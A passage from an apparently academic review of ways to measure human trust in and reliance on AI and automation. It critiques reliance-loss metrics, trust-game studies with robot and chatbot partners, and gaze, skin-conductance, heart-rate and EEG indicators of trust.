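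| Someone who always switches | 100% | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| The day consultant | 0% | 70 | 70 | 2 | 0 |

X and the person who always switches have the same score for different reasons. X switches exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker but in the wrong cases, so Guo and colleagues would not say that X over-relies. On a case-by-case definition, X over-relies five times and under-relies five times. The person who always switches has no discrimination loss because they treat every case alike, so the lack of loss does not show any skill at discrimination.

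Guo and colleagues suggest that telling people how accurate the AI is could reduce reliance loss, while discrimination loss calls for better information about individual cases or more motivation to use it. Measuring the losses in points also shows how much a reliance problem matters. If the doctor and the AI were equally likely to be right about every disputed X-ray, a switch rate far from the ideal would not lower the doctor's expected score.

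This changes how to read some earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not make people more accurate when they answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help, and suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people in this experiment did switch more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but they lost very few points that way and far more by switching on the wrong questions. In an experiment on predicting rearrest, people who answered before they saw the advice had a lower reliance loss than people who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making people answer first could therefore improve how much they rely on an AI without helping them choose when to rely on it.

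The benchmark is the weak point of the method. When every case is different, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right in cases exactly like it. If they use the actual outcomes instead, the ideal decision-maker knows things no one could have known at the time, and real people's discrimination looks worse than it was. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculated a more cautious benchmark from groups of similar cases, and their conclusions held. The table above has the same problem. If nothing in the 30 disputed X-rays could show who was right, the benchmark would fall to 80, and X would have missed no visible evidence. X's score would also include some luck, since random switching at the same rate gives only 77 on average.

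### Bad luck, good luck and questions without answers

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to any definition that judges reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer, she should follow the AI. Yet if this is the one case in 100,000 that the AI gets wrong, her decision counts as overreliance under the usual definition. They also imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under that definition it was appropriate to follow the advice in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

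Fok and Weld call this standard "outcome-graded". They prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which a person should follow the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would. That expectation depends on what she knows about the AI. Experienced photographers let a camera set the exposure most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. A doctor who knows an AI almost never raises a false alarm can accept its positive findings and spend her time on the negative ones.

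Their objection is convincing for single decisions but weaker for averages. If researchers randomly assign people to two interfaces and give them the same cases, unforeseeable errors should affect both groups about equally, so a difference in overreliance between the groups is still meaningful. But researchers cannot treat zero overreliance as the target. Schemmer and colleagues accept this, since nobody can detect errors that follow no pattern.

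The strategy-graded standard is hard to apply because researchers must estimate how well each person and the AI would do on each kind of case. If they use only overall accuracy, they will wrongly count a photographer who overrides the camera in snow as underrelying on it. If they use finer categories, they need many more decisions from each person.

Luck could raise or lower both ratios in the hotel review experiment because each participant had only about four cases for each ratio. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to switch in four cases would have a 1 in 16 chance of a perfect score for relative AI reliance. People can also have good reasons to reject correct advice. Fok and Weld mention AI systems that give a correct answer with a wrong explanation. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis because the explanation refers to a mark outside the lung has reasoned sensibly, but both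 ratios are calculated only from results.

Another of Fok and Weld's examples is less damaging to outcome-graded reliance. On their own, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, on a task where the AI is right only 10% of the time but its explanations show when it is. Both accept its right answers and otherwise decide for themselves, so Avery finishes at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake at 55%. Fok and Weld consider it a shortcoming that both get nearly perfect reliance scores despite such different results. But Blake uses the AI as well as Avery does and is just worse at the task. A measure of reliance should separate skill at using the AI from skill at the task, as long as nobody takes a perfect score to mean good decisions.

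All these measures require someone to know the right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed them mostly for classification tasks with a fixed correct answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks. Experts can sometimes supply a standard instead. In Mishra and colleagues' study, three automotive specialists decided which used-car prices were reasonable, so "overreliance" means following the AI when the specialists disagreed with it. This standard is acceptable for used cars because specialists know more about them than most buyers do.

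A standard for appropriate reliance is harder to justify for personal and moral advice, which, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes, may have no single correct answer. A strategy-graded standard has the same problem, because it depends on whether the AI can be expected to do better than the person, which requires some measure of doing better. If a woman plans to turn down a job abroad and accepts it after talking to a chatbot, a researcher can record that she switched. The researcher would have to know that she should have turned the job down to call the switch overreliance.

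## Trust games with human and machine partners compared with survey questions

Researchers cannot score reliance on advice as right or wrong when the question has no correct answer. A game played for money avoids this problem because its rules fix what each choice costs and earns. Economists have long used one such game, the trust game, to measure trust between strangers. More recently, researchers have replaced one of the strangers with a robot or a chatbot.

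### The rules and the selfish prediction

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the trust game in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995). A sender chooses how much of a sum, such as $10, to send to an anonymous partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner chooses how much of the tripled sum to return. Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust. But sending money is a behavior, so like reliance, it is at most a consequence of trust.

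If the sender sends x dollars and the partner returns a share q of the tripled sum, the sender finishes with:

10 − x + 3qx

A sender who starts with $10 gains by sending money if the partner returns more than a third of the tripled amount. If she sends $6, the partner receives $18, and she finishes with $13 if the partner returns half of it or $8.50 if the partner returns a quarter.

A partner who cares only about money will return nothing, since the game ends with his decision. A sender who expects this will send nothing, although both players could have earned more. Real players rarely behave this way. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports that people typically send about half their money.

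### Why people send money

The amount sent depends on the sender's attitude to risk and also on what she expects of the partner. Suppose two senders both think that the partner has an 80% chance of returning half of the tripled sum and a 20% chance of returning nothing. Each dollar sent brings back 0.8 × $1.50 = $1.20 on average, so a sender who cares only about her average winnings sends all $10. If the other sender is risk-averse and maximizes the average logarithm of her final sum, a standard way to model risk aversion, she sends $4. The usual measure would then show the first sender trusting the partner more than twice as much as the second, even though they have the same expectations.

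A third sender might expect nothing back and still send $4, because the partner receives three dollars for each dollar he gives up. *Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018) cites work by Cox (2004) suggesting that people send money both out of generosity and in the hope of a return. Experimenters can measure generosity with a version of the game in which the partner cannot return anything, and risk tolerance with a lottery that offers the same odds. They usually have to ask senders what they expect of the partner.

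Studies have given mixed results on whether survey answers match how people play trust games with each other. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) found that students' answers to standard survey questions about trust predicted how much they returned as partners better than how much they sent. Past behavior, such as lending things to friends, better predicted how much they sent. But *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Oksanen, Savela and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2008 study by Evans and Revelle in which people with higher survey trust sent more.

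*Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (Collins and Juvina, 2021) found a correlation of 0.33 between people's general tendency to trust and how much they sent in the first round of a repeated game. That would account for about 11% of the variation in the amount sent, but the sample was small and the result could be due to chance (p = .08).

### A partner that has no use for money

*Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) lists the conditions that game theorists set for a trust game. The sender must lose if the partner betrays her and gain if he does not. The partner must be tempted to betray her, but must also do better by repaying her than if she had sent nothing. The conditions on the partner are hard to apply to a robot, which gains nothing from keeping money.

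Schniter and colleagues dealt with this by telling participants exactly how their robot worked. Each of 229 senders had $10 and played one of three nearly identical games. In the first, the partner was another person. In the second, the partner was a robot that picked its return at random from the amounts people in the first game had returned after receiving the same sum, and nobody got the money it kept. The third game used the same robot, but the money it kept went to a person who made no decisions.

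*Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (Cominelli, Feri and colleagues, 2021) used a different game, in which the partner could make a promise. The 162 participants were students in Pisa, who played with a lifelike humanoid robot, a computer in a box that lit up, or an actress. A participant who chose "Out" got €5. If she chose "In", the partner could take €14 and leave her nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave her €12 with a probability of 5/6. A roll was worth €10 to her on average, so she could expect to earn more from "In" than from "Out" if she thought the partner was more than 50% likely to roll. Participants knew that the machines followed their own rules and did not choose at random.

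Oksanen and colleagues asked 1,077 Americans to imagine that they had $1,000 and could send any part of it to a partner called "Michael" or "jdrx894". Some read that the partner was a robot, some that it was an artificial intelligence, and the rest saw only the name. Everyone received $0.90, whatever they decided.

| Study | Sender's stake | Human or unspecified partner | Machine partner |
|---|---|---|---|
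| Schniter and colleagues | $10 in cash | $6.01 sent | $6.11 sent when nobody got the robot's money; $6.18 when a person did |
| Cominelli and colleagues | €5 in cash | 60% chose "In" | 80% with the humanoid; 77% with the computer box |
| Oksanen and colleagues | An imaginary $1,000 | $454 sent to a partner with only a name | $473 sent to an AI; $498 to a robot |

People were no less willing to take a risk with a machine than with a person in any of these studies. The near-identical amounts in Schniter and colleagues' study do not establish that people trust robots as much as other people, because the robot copied human decisions and senders in all three games were therefore betting on how generous people are. The researchers had predicted equal amounts partly for this reason. With groups of this size, the true averages for the human partner and the first robot could also differ by about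 a dollar in either direction.

In one of the two robot games, only the sender could benefit from sending money, yet people sent almost as much as when another person stood to gain. Generosity therefore seems to explain little of the sending in this experiment. Sending was not especially profitable either. Senders with a human partner got back about 34% of the tripled money, just over the third they needed to break even, and finished with an average of $10.14.

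Participants' ratings of their emotions after the game did depend on the partner. In all three games, participants were more content and less frustrated the more they had earned. But those who had sent less felt guiltier only if another person could have benefited. The standardized regression coefficient relating guilt to the amount sent was −0.54 with a human partner, −0.32 with a robot that earned money for a person, and 0.00 with a robot that earned money for nobody. Senders were also more grateful for a good return, and angrier about a bad one, when a person had chosen it. Two people can therefore send the same amount while having quite different attitudes to their partner.

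Cominelli and colleagues conclude that a robot's promise increases trust among people who see the robot as very humanlike. Among participants who rated the robot as highly humanlike, all 10 who heard a promise chose "In", compared with 11 of the 13 (85%) who heard a message without one. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.31. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the actress, with 86% choosing "In" after a promise and 53% without one, while the computer's promises made no difference. Participants rated the robot after making their choice, so deciding to trust it may have made it seem more human.

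The finding that people took fewer risks with the human also calls for caution, because the actress wore the robot's hair and clothes, kept her face still and recited the robot's lines. People might reasonably hesitate to trust someone who behaves like that.

In Oksanen and colleagues' study, the differences between robot, AI and unspecified partners could be due to chance (p = .12). The name had a clearer effect: people sent "jdrx894" about $63 more than "Michael". Participants who saw only a name may have imagined either a person or a program, so the study does not directly compare humans with machines. Participants also could not lose any money, so the study is closer to a survey question about money than to a trust game.

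### Differences that appear over repeated rounds

A trust game needs more than one round to show how people respond when a partner does not repay them. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds with each of six partners, some labeled as human and some as AI. Every partner was a program that repaid investments with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, which participants did not know. People invested equally in both kinds of partner at first. Over the rounds, they invested more often in the AI partners and were less likely to stop investing in them after a loss.

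Tan and colleagues explain this with a model of learning in which people revise their expectations after each round. After a loss, the rule is roughly:

new expectation = old expectation × (1 − learning rate)

The estimated learning rate for losses was lower with AI partners, while the rate for gains did not differ detectably. For example, someone who expects repayment with a probability of 0.60 lowers that expectation to 0.42 after one loss if her learning rate is 0.3, but only to 0.54 if it is 0.1.

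Tan and colleagues interpret this as more resilient trust in AI, but it could equally be poor calibration. People's investment in human partners fell faster when those partners repaid less often, as it should, but there was no detectable difference of this kind among AI partners. In the model's estimates, people also chose more randomly with AI partners, which suggests they gave less attention to what they had learned about them.

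Two smaller studies give some support to the pattern. In Collins and Juvina's game, participants divided points among three partners for 120 rounds and earned a bonus that depended on the result. A program controlled all the partners, but some participants believed they were playing with people and others believed they were playing with algorithms. When the partners became less generous, participants withdrew their points faster from supposed humans than from supposed algorithms, but the effect was tiny.

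Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, gave 44 people $50 in real money and had them lend between $1 and $13 per round to a partner who collected boxes in a virtual maze. The partner was supposedly a person or a small humanoid robot, but every run was prerecorded. In the third and fourth rounds, the partner returned less than before. Participants then lent more to the robot than to the human, although their ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity did not detectably differ between the two. The robot stood on a desk beside the participant, while the human sat in another room, so the robot's presence, rather than its being a machine, could explain the difference in loans.

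In Collins and Juvina's study, ratings and behavior did agree. One partner was available in every round, another in about every third round, and another in about every sixth. All three returned the same share of what they received, but participants sent more to the partner that was always available and rated it as more trustworthy (3.58, compared with 2.90 and 2.76 for the others). Participants gave these ratings after 120 rounds of play, so they may have chosen ratings consistent with their earlier decisions.

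### Two robots and a correlation of 0.43

*Exploring Human-Robot Trust Through the Investment Game* (Arts, Zörner and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust measured by the game and trust measured by a questionnaire. Participants commanded a fictional spaceship with two robot officers. In each of four emergencies, the robots recommended opposite solutions in incomprehensible jargon. The participant then divided seven energy cells among the first robot, the second robot and the ship's engine, with no money at stake.

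The correlation does not relate the number of cells a person invested to how much that person trusted robots. It relates two comparisons between the robots:

allocation score = (cells for robot 2 − cells for robot 1) / (cells for both robots)

relative trust = trust rating of robot 2 − trust rating of robot 1

Someone who gives one robot one cell and the other two, and keeps four, has an allocation score of 1/3. Someone who gives them two and four cells and keeps one has the same score, despite relying on the robots twice as much. A positive correlation therefore means that people tended to give more cells to the robot they later rated as more trustworthy. It does not establish that people who trusted robots more gave them more cells overall.

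The figure also comes from only 29 of the 45 people who completed the experiment. Arts and colleagues analyzed the other 16 separately because they had kept changing which robot they favored or had invested very little. The correlation for these 16 was −0.24, which could easily be chance. Weighted by group size, the two correlations average about 0.2. Arts and colleagues suspect that the 16 were testing the system or not engaged in the story, and this may be right. But they noticed these patterns while exploring the data, and leaving out people whose investments showed no steady preference makes it easier to find a match between investments and preferences. The result therefore only weakly supports their conclusion that the game is a reliable measure of trust in robots.

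### Humanlike chatbots in six countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of measure with a chatbot in a much larger study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their national language for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. All of them knew it was an AI.

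The researchers tested four versions of the chatbot, each with about 600 users, by varying its design and its manner. The design was either humanlike (a human emoji, a local first name, informal language and uneven response times) or machinelike (a robot emoji and a fast, neutral style). The manner was either warm, with empathy and follow-up questions, or factual.

Participants then answered three questions: how much they trusted the AI, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other people. They also played a trust game in which each had 100 points, later converted into money, and could send any number to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the model's output determined how many came back. Participants read that nobody knew how the AI would decide and that it aimed to maximize its own points.

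As intended, users rated the most humanlike version as more humanlike than the least humanlike one, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. But across all six countries, neither survey trust nor the number of points sent rose detectably. The difference in points sent between these two versions had a p-value of 0.97. The samples were large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, so a substantial average effect on points sent is unlikely.

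On average, then, the design affected neither survey trust nor the number of points people sent. This is little evidence that the two measure the same thing, because both averages could stay flat whether people who report more trust send more points, fewer points or the same number. A correlation between each person's survey answers and the points they sent would show which, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues do not report one.

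The results by country from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also give no clear evidence of whether self-reported and behavioral trust changed together within a country. In Brazil, people reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot. In Japan, people reported less trust in the version with a humanlike design and a factual manner than in the least humanlike version. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say that humanlike design raised both self-reported and behavioral measures of trust, engagement and emotional attachment in some groups. But for the changes in trust in Brazil and Japan, they mention only what people reported, not how many points they sent.

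The country results are also exploratory. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only differences of 0.40 standard deviations or more. Comparing three versions with the least humanlike one in six countries gives 18 comparisons for each survey question. If the design had no effect anywhere, about one of these would still fall below p = .05 on average.

It is reasonable to expect the survey and the game to give different results, because one survey question was about whether the chatbot's information was correct, while the game was about whether an AI playing for points would give some of them back. A user could believe, without contradiction, that the chatbot gives accurate cooking tips and that it would keep all the points. The humanlike design did not detectably change how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was, and Schimmelpfennig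 and colleagues suggest this might explain why trust did not rise.

### What a game can show about reliance on advice

Razin and Feigh point out that trust games remove questions of capability by design. Any partner can return the money, so the sender only has to consider whether it will. Some economists see this as an advantage because it isolates a purer form of trust. For research on AI advice, however, it leaves out the main reason to doubt the adviser, which is usually competence. The hospital's X-ray classifier has nothing to gain from a wrong diagnosis, but the night doctor worries that it will miss a case of pneumonia.

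The alternative to trusting is also different. A sender who keeps her $10 is certain to have it, while a doctor who ignores the AI has to rely on her own reading. Self-confidence affects how much weight people give to advice, but it plays no part in the standard game. Someone could send nothing to an AI because she dislikes gambling, and still accept its diagnoses because she knows she is bad at reading X-rays.

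Alarcon and colleagues' maze game did include competence. For some participants, the partner returned little in the third and fourth rounds because it ran into buildings and missed boxes. For others, the partner collected boxes that paid only itself, or performed well but returned less than it had promised. The partner returned the same amount in each case. Participants' ratings of the partner's ability fell most when it had performed badly, but their loans did not detectably depend on the reason for the loss. With only about seven people for each combination of partner and reason, the study could have missed a real difference. Still, a lender who expects to lose money has the same reason to lend less whether she suspects incompetence or dishonesty, so researchers need to ask her which one she suspects.

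Trust games are better suited to AI systems that may serve interests in conflict with the user's. A shopping assistant may favor sponsored products, and an AI agent may negotiate on behalf of another company. Users of such systems have to judge whether the system will take advantage of them, so the amount they are willing to risk in the game is relevant evidence of their trust.

The amount people send in a trust game does not show whether they trust an AI system too much, because that depends on how much the system returns. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses the game to measure how much language models return, and warns that making people trust these models as much as possible could encourage overreliance. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that language models repaid trust differently from people when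 the game lasted several rounds. If senders expect an AI to repay them the way a person would, they could therefore send too much or too little.

For systems that only give advice, researchers can pay participants for accurate final answers, as many judge-advisor experiments do. This keeps real money at stake without a partner who is tempted to keep it. Participants then risk money on whether the AI's judgment is better than their own, which is much closer to the decision a doctor on a night shift makes about whether to follow an AI's advice.

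## Gaze, physiological and neural indicators of trust

Even McGrath and colleagues' three-statement questionnaire interrupts the task each time people fill it in. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, add that ratings make people self-conscious about their trust. Sensors can record people's eyes, skin, heart and brain while they work, but no sensor measures trust directly.

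### From a signal back to trust

To use a bodily signal as a measure of trust, a researcher has to assume that trust changes some mental process, such as worry, and that this process changes the signal. She also has to assume that nothing else in the task changes the signal as much. Without that last assumption, she can't infer a person's trust from the signal, even if she can predict the signal from their trust.

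Kohn and colleagues describe working backwards from observed behavior to its causes as psychology's "inverse problem", and bodily signals raise it too. Suppose that 30% of a system's users distrust it, and that skin conductance rises in 80% of them while they use it. It also rises in 60% of the users who trust the system, because the task is stressful. Then:

P(distrust | rise) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70) ≈ 0.36

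Observing a rise in skin conductance increases the researcher's estimate that a user distrusts the system only from 30% to 36%. If conductance rose in just 5% of the users who trust the system, the same calculation would give 87%. An experiment can therefore show that distrust raises skin conductance even though skin conductance is of little use for identifying which users distrust the system. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) accordingly treat construct validity as the main test of any trust measure, ahead of objectivity or convenience.

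| Signal | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer looks at the automation | Less need to check it | A demanding second task, boredom, the position of the display |
| Lower skin conductance | Less stress | Easier work, fatigue, a cool room |
| Greater heart-rate variability | Less stress | Easier work, rest, slower breathing |
| Larger brain response to the system's error | The error was unexpected | Errors are rare, or the person is paying closer attention |
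| More blood oxygen in a brain region | Depends on the region | Any other mental work that uses the region |

### Looking less often

Eyes move in quick jumps separated by pauses called fixations. Researchers mark the part of the screen or dashboard that shows the automation and either add up the length of the fixations there (dwell time) or count the separate looks per minute (monitoring rate). A driver who looks at the automation 12 times in a four-minute drive, for half a second each time, has a monitoring rate of three per minute and a dwell time of six seconds, or 2.5% of the drive.

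Less checking suggests more trust because someone who expects a system to work well has little reason to watch it. Kohn and colleagues point out that measuring gaze is another way to measure monitoring behavior. An eye tracker records what a person does, so gaze is closer to a measure of reliance than to a direct measure of attitude, even though most reviews list it with heartbeats and brain waves.

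The best-known evidence comes from a driving simulator study in which Hergeth and colleagues (2016) gave 35 people a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. Those who reported more trust checked on the automation less often, and people whose trust grew during the session also checked less as it went on. The correlations were near −0.25, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in monitoring, though Walker and colleagues, who include Hergeth, call the relationship strong. For a single correlation of that size among 35 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.09. Patton's pooled correlation between trust and monitoring is −0.14 or −0.31, depending on whether one study is included.

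The correlation between gaze and trust also depends on which kind of trust the questionnaire measures. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which people monitored a system with automated help. It separated trust based on performance (how well the automation works), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). People with more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less. It found no such correlation for the other two kinds, although three experiments could easily miss a weak one. This makes sense because looking at a gauge can reveal whether the automation has missed a fault, but not what its designers intended. A questionnaire that averages all three kinds of trust, as many do, would then correlate less with gaze than its performance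 questions alone.

### Other reasons to look away

A simple model of checking shows why the monitoring rate is ambiguous. Suppose that each look at the automation costs c, because it takes attention from something else. Faults are rare and occur λ times per minute, and an unnoticed fault costs L per minute. Someone who looks every T minutes pays c/T per minute for looking. A fault goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so she also pays λLT/2 per minute for noticing faults late. The total is lowest when:

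monitoring rate = 1/T = √(λL / 2c)

If an operator comes to trust a system more, believing its faults are a quarter as common as she had thought, she should look at it half as often. The same drop should follow if her other work becomes so demanding that looking away from it does four times as much harm, or if the stakes fall to a quarter of what they were. The eye tracker records the same change in all three cases.

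People are expected to look less at automation they trust more, but in experiments a heavier workload can reverse this pattern. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* describes a typical set-up, in which 40 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square while they also handled a communication task and watched four gauges. An automated warning system that was 70% reliable helped with the gauges. In the harder version, the force that moved the target varied twice as fast. Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, summarizes earlier experiments with this kind of task, in which people both looked at the automation less and trusted it less when the tracking became harder. A researcher with only the gaze data would have concluded that their trust had gone up.

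Sato relays the explanation that people who rarely look at a system trust it less because they get a less accurate picture of what it does. If so, looking at a system builds trust, which in turn reduces looking. These opposing effects could bring the correlation between gaze and trust close to zero even though both are real.

How often people check an automated system also depends on their surroundings. In *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams*, people looked back at an automated teammate more often when the environment was more complex, and less often when the teammate was more versatile. The effect of boredom is harder to rule out. During a long, uneventful drive, a person may stop checking the display because nothing happens on it, and her trust rating may rise over the same hour for the same reason. Hergeth and colleagues found that trust rose as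 monitoring fell during the session, which is consistent with trust reducing monitoring but also with both simply changing over time.

Display layout can cause differences in gaze that are unrelated to trust when two products are compared. People look more at a bright moving display, and they glance in passing at one beside the steering wheel. They can also notice a large warning light without looking straight at it. Kohn and colleagues recommend gaze for tasks where the automation has its own clearly separate area, and would count only looks made when trust is relevant.

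Gaze comparisons are safest when the task and display stay the same and only the system's quality changes. Stites and colleagues describe a roughly similar experiment by de Visser and others, in which people spent longer watching an automated parking system that they said they trusted less. This supports using gaze to compare two systems more strongly than it supports using gaze to rank two drivers by trust, because drivers may differ in how easily they get bored or how hard they find any other task they are doing.

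*Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (2024) aims to infer from eye movements whether an operator's trust is calibrated. Even with a perfect record of when the operator checks the system, a researcher would need the system's real fault rate to tell whether the operator checks enough. By the formula above, one look every ten minutes may be ideal for a system that almost never fails but reckless for one that fails every hour.

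### Skin conductance and heartbeats

Researchers measure skin conductance, also called electrodermal activity, by attaching two electrodes to the hand or fingers and recording how easily a weak current passes between them. Emotional arousal makes the sweat glands more active, and the sweat raises conductance. Researchers usually argue that a trusted partner makes a task less stressful, so lower conductance indicates more trust.

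Heart-rate variability is the variation in time from one beat to the next. Researchers often compute it by squaring the differences between successive intervals, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 50, and the result is about 54 milliseconds. For intervals of 815, 825, 815 and 825 milliseconds, the result is 10 milliseconds, although the average heart rate is the same. Stress tends to make the beat more regular, so researchers interpret high variability as a sign of calm, and therefore of trust.

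Both arguments establish only arousal, which has many causes. According to Kohn and colleagues, skin conductance rises with anxiety, mental effort and pleasant excitement. The night doctor's conductance will rise when a patient collapses or when she drinks a coffee, whatever she thinks of the X-ray classifier. Calm isn't better evidence of trust, because a doctor who has decided to ignore the classifier and read every image herself may also be relaxed.

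Experiments that vary the quality of the automation do not remove this problem. Wang (2018), in *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, assigned people to a simulated car that drove either perfectly or poorly, recorded their gaze and skin conductance, and asked about trust after each phase of driving. The design is sensible for gaze, but a car that drives badly alarms its passengers directly, so the poor car could produce higher skin conductance and lower trust ratings even if distrust had no effect on skin conductance. A better test would compare two cars that drive identically but that passengers trust to different degrees.

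Heart measures have a poor record so far. Stites and colleagues cite an experiment by Tenhundfeld and others in which people used a self-driving golf cart while the team recorded questionnaire answers, behavior, heart rate and heart-rate variability. There was little agreement among the measures. Tenhundfeld and colleagues attributed this to different timescales, since they took the heart data over about 20 seconds after each incident. Stites and colleagues add a simpler explanation, that heart rate may reflect stress or workload more than trust. Kohn and colleagues count another study as a success, but it used a smaller jump in heart rate during a simulated accident as one part of a combined trust measure, so the result doesn't show how much the heart data contributed.

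Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as the primary measure of trust, and doubt that either will ever correlate more than moderately with it. Based on the evidence here, expecting even a moderate correlation is optimistic unless an experiment holds stress and workload constant.

### Brain responses to a machine's mistakes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The brain's response to a single event is small compared with the rest of the signal, so researchers repeat the event many times and average the stretches of recording that follow it. This average is called the event-related potential. Activity unrelated to the event tends to cancel in the average, and its standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of repetitions. If it is 10 microvolts for one event, it is 2.5 for an average of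 16 events and 1.25 for an average of 64.

Two other techniques measure blood oxygen, which changes when a brain region becomes more active. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a strong magnetic field and locates activity well, but the person must lie in a scanner. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull from a cap that people can wear at a desk, but it reaches only the outer layers of the brain. Blood flow lags behind the brain's electrical activity by seconds, so neither technique can follow a reaction as closely as EEG. Kohn and colleagues report that researchers have used fMRI to distinguish trust in people from trust in machines, and fNIRS to study suspicion. These differences between conditions do not show that a scan can reveal how much one person trusts a system, because the same regions are active in other kinds of thinking.

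The EEG studies mostly build on the flanker task. A person sees a row of symbols such as HHSHH and must quickly press the button for the middle one, while the symbols on either side make it easy to press the wrong button. About 50 milliseconds after a mistake, a negative voltage called the error-related negativity appears over the front of the head. A positive voltage called the error positivity follows at 200 to 300 milliseconds and seems to reflect awareness of the error. Similar responses can occur when people watch someone else make the mistake.

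In an experiment described by Stites and colleagues, de Visser and colleagues (2018) had people watch a supposed machine learning algorithm do the task. It was right either 60% or 90% of the time, and participants read that either experts or novices had built it. The negativity appeared after the algorithm's errors but did not depend on how reliable it was. The positivity was larger after errors than after correct answers, and larger for the 90% algorithm than for the 60% one. The builders' supposed expertise made no difference. People who reported more trust had a larger positivity after errors, and the researchers concluded that errors stand out more to someone who trusts the machine.

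Stites and colleagues ran a variation with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories, a US research center. Participants saw a white letter, S or H, and then a model's answer in yellow. Each person saw 160 answers from each of four simulated models. Two models were right 60% of the time and the other two 90%. At each level of accuracy, one model did equally well on both letters and the other did better on one of them. Half of the participants knew in advance which letter that was. After each model, people rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

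The results only partly matched the earlier study. Stites and colleagues found no error-related negativity to the models' mistakes. They did find the positivity, but it was no larger for the more reliable models. Reliability did affect a later positive response, over the back of the head at 500 to 700 milliseconds, which was larger for the 90% models' errors than for the 60% models'. Any rare event, such as an occasional high tone in a series of low ones, produces a similar response. The 90% models made 16 errors each and the 60% models made 64, so the effect may come from rarity rather than trust. Testing a model that was right only 10% of the time would help to settle this. Nobody would trust such a model, but if rarity is the cause, its correct answers should produce the large response.

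The link to people's own trust ratings is weaker still. Stites and colleagues computed 12 correlations, one for each of the three brain responses with each of the four models. Only one was significant, at −0.486, for the late response to the 60% model that did better on one letter. They report a corrected p-value of .032, but a correlation of that size among 24 people has an uncorrected p-value of about .016, so the correction only doubled it. Multiplying by four, for the four models, gives .064, and multiplying by 12, for all the correlations, gives about .19, so the result could well be due to chance.

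The 2026 result also has the opposite sign from the 2018 finding, though for a different brain response. In 2018, people who trusted more reacted more strongly to errors, and in 2026 they reacted less strongly. For the response that de Visser and colleagues had linked to trust, three of the four new correlations were slightly negative. Either direction is plausible, since trusting people may be more surprised by mistakes, and people who hardly register mistakes may keep trusting. While both explanations remain possible, researchers can't tell from a strong response whether a person trusts the machine a lot or a little.

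The trust ratings were more sensitive than the brain responses to one difference in accuracy. The uneven model, which was 60% accurate overall, identified one letter correctly 80% of the time and the other 40% of the time. Participants rated it as clearly more trustworthy on its better letter, but none of the brain responses differed between the two letters. Participants only watched, so they had no decision to make and nothing at stake. Stites and colleagues chose this design to isolate the first reaction to an error, but it is doubtful how much trust there was to measure without any risk.

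### Predicting trust from many signals at once

Even if each signal has several causes, combining signals might help distinguish between those causes. For example, a high heart rate could mean distrust if the person often looks at the automation, or workload if their eyes stay fixed on another task. Researchers therefore train statistical models on many signals together. Some models are classifiers, which sort moments into high and low trust, and others predict a trust rating.

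Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, recorded an unusually wide set of signals: heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance, EEG, fNIRS and gaze. Twelve people each completed six trials a day on four days, working with simulated systems that searched satellite data for troop movements and were right either 67% or 84% of the time. Every 45 seconds the task paused and the person moved a slider to show how strongly they agreed that they trusted the system, which produced 2,304 ratings between 0 and 1.

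The team fitted a regression to five of the six trials from each day and used it to predict the ratings in the sixth. They scored the predictions with:

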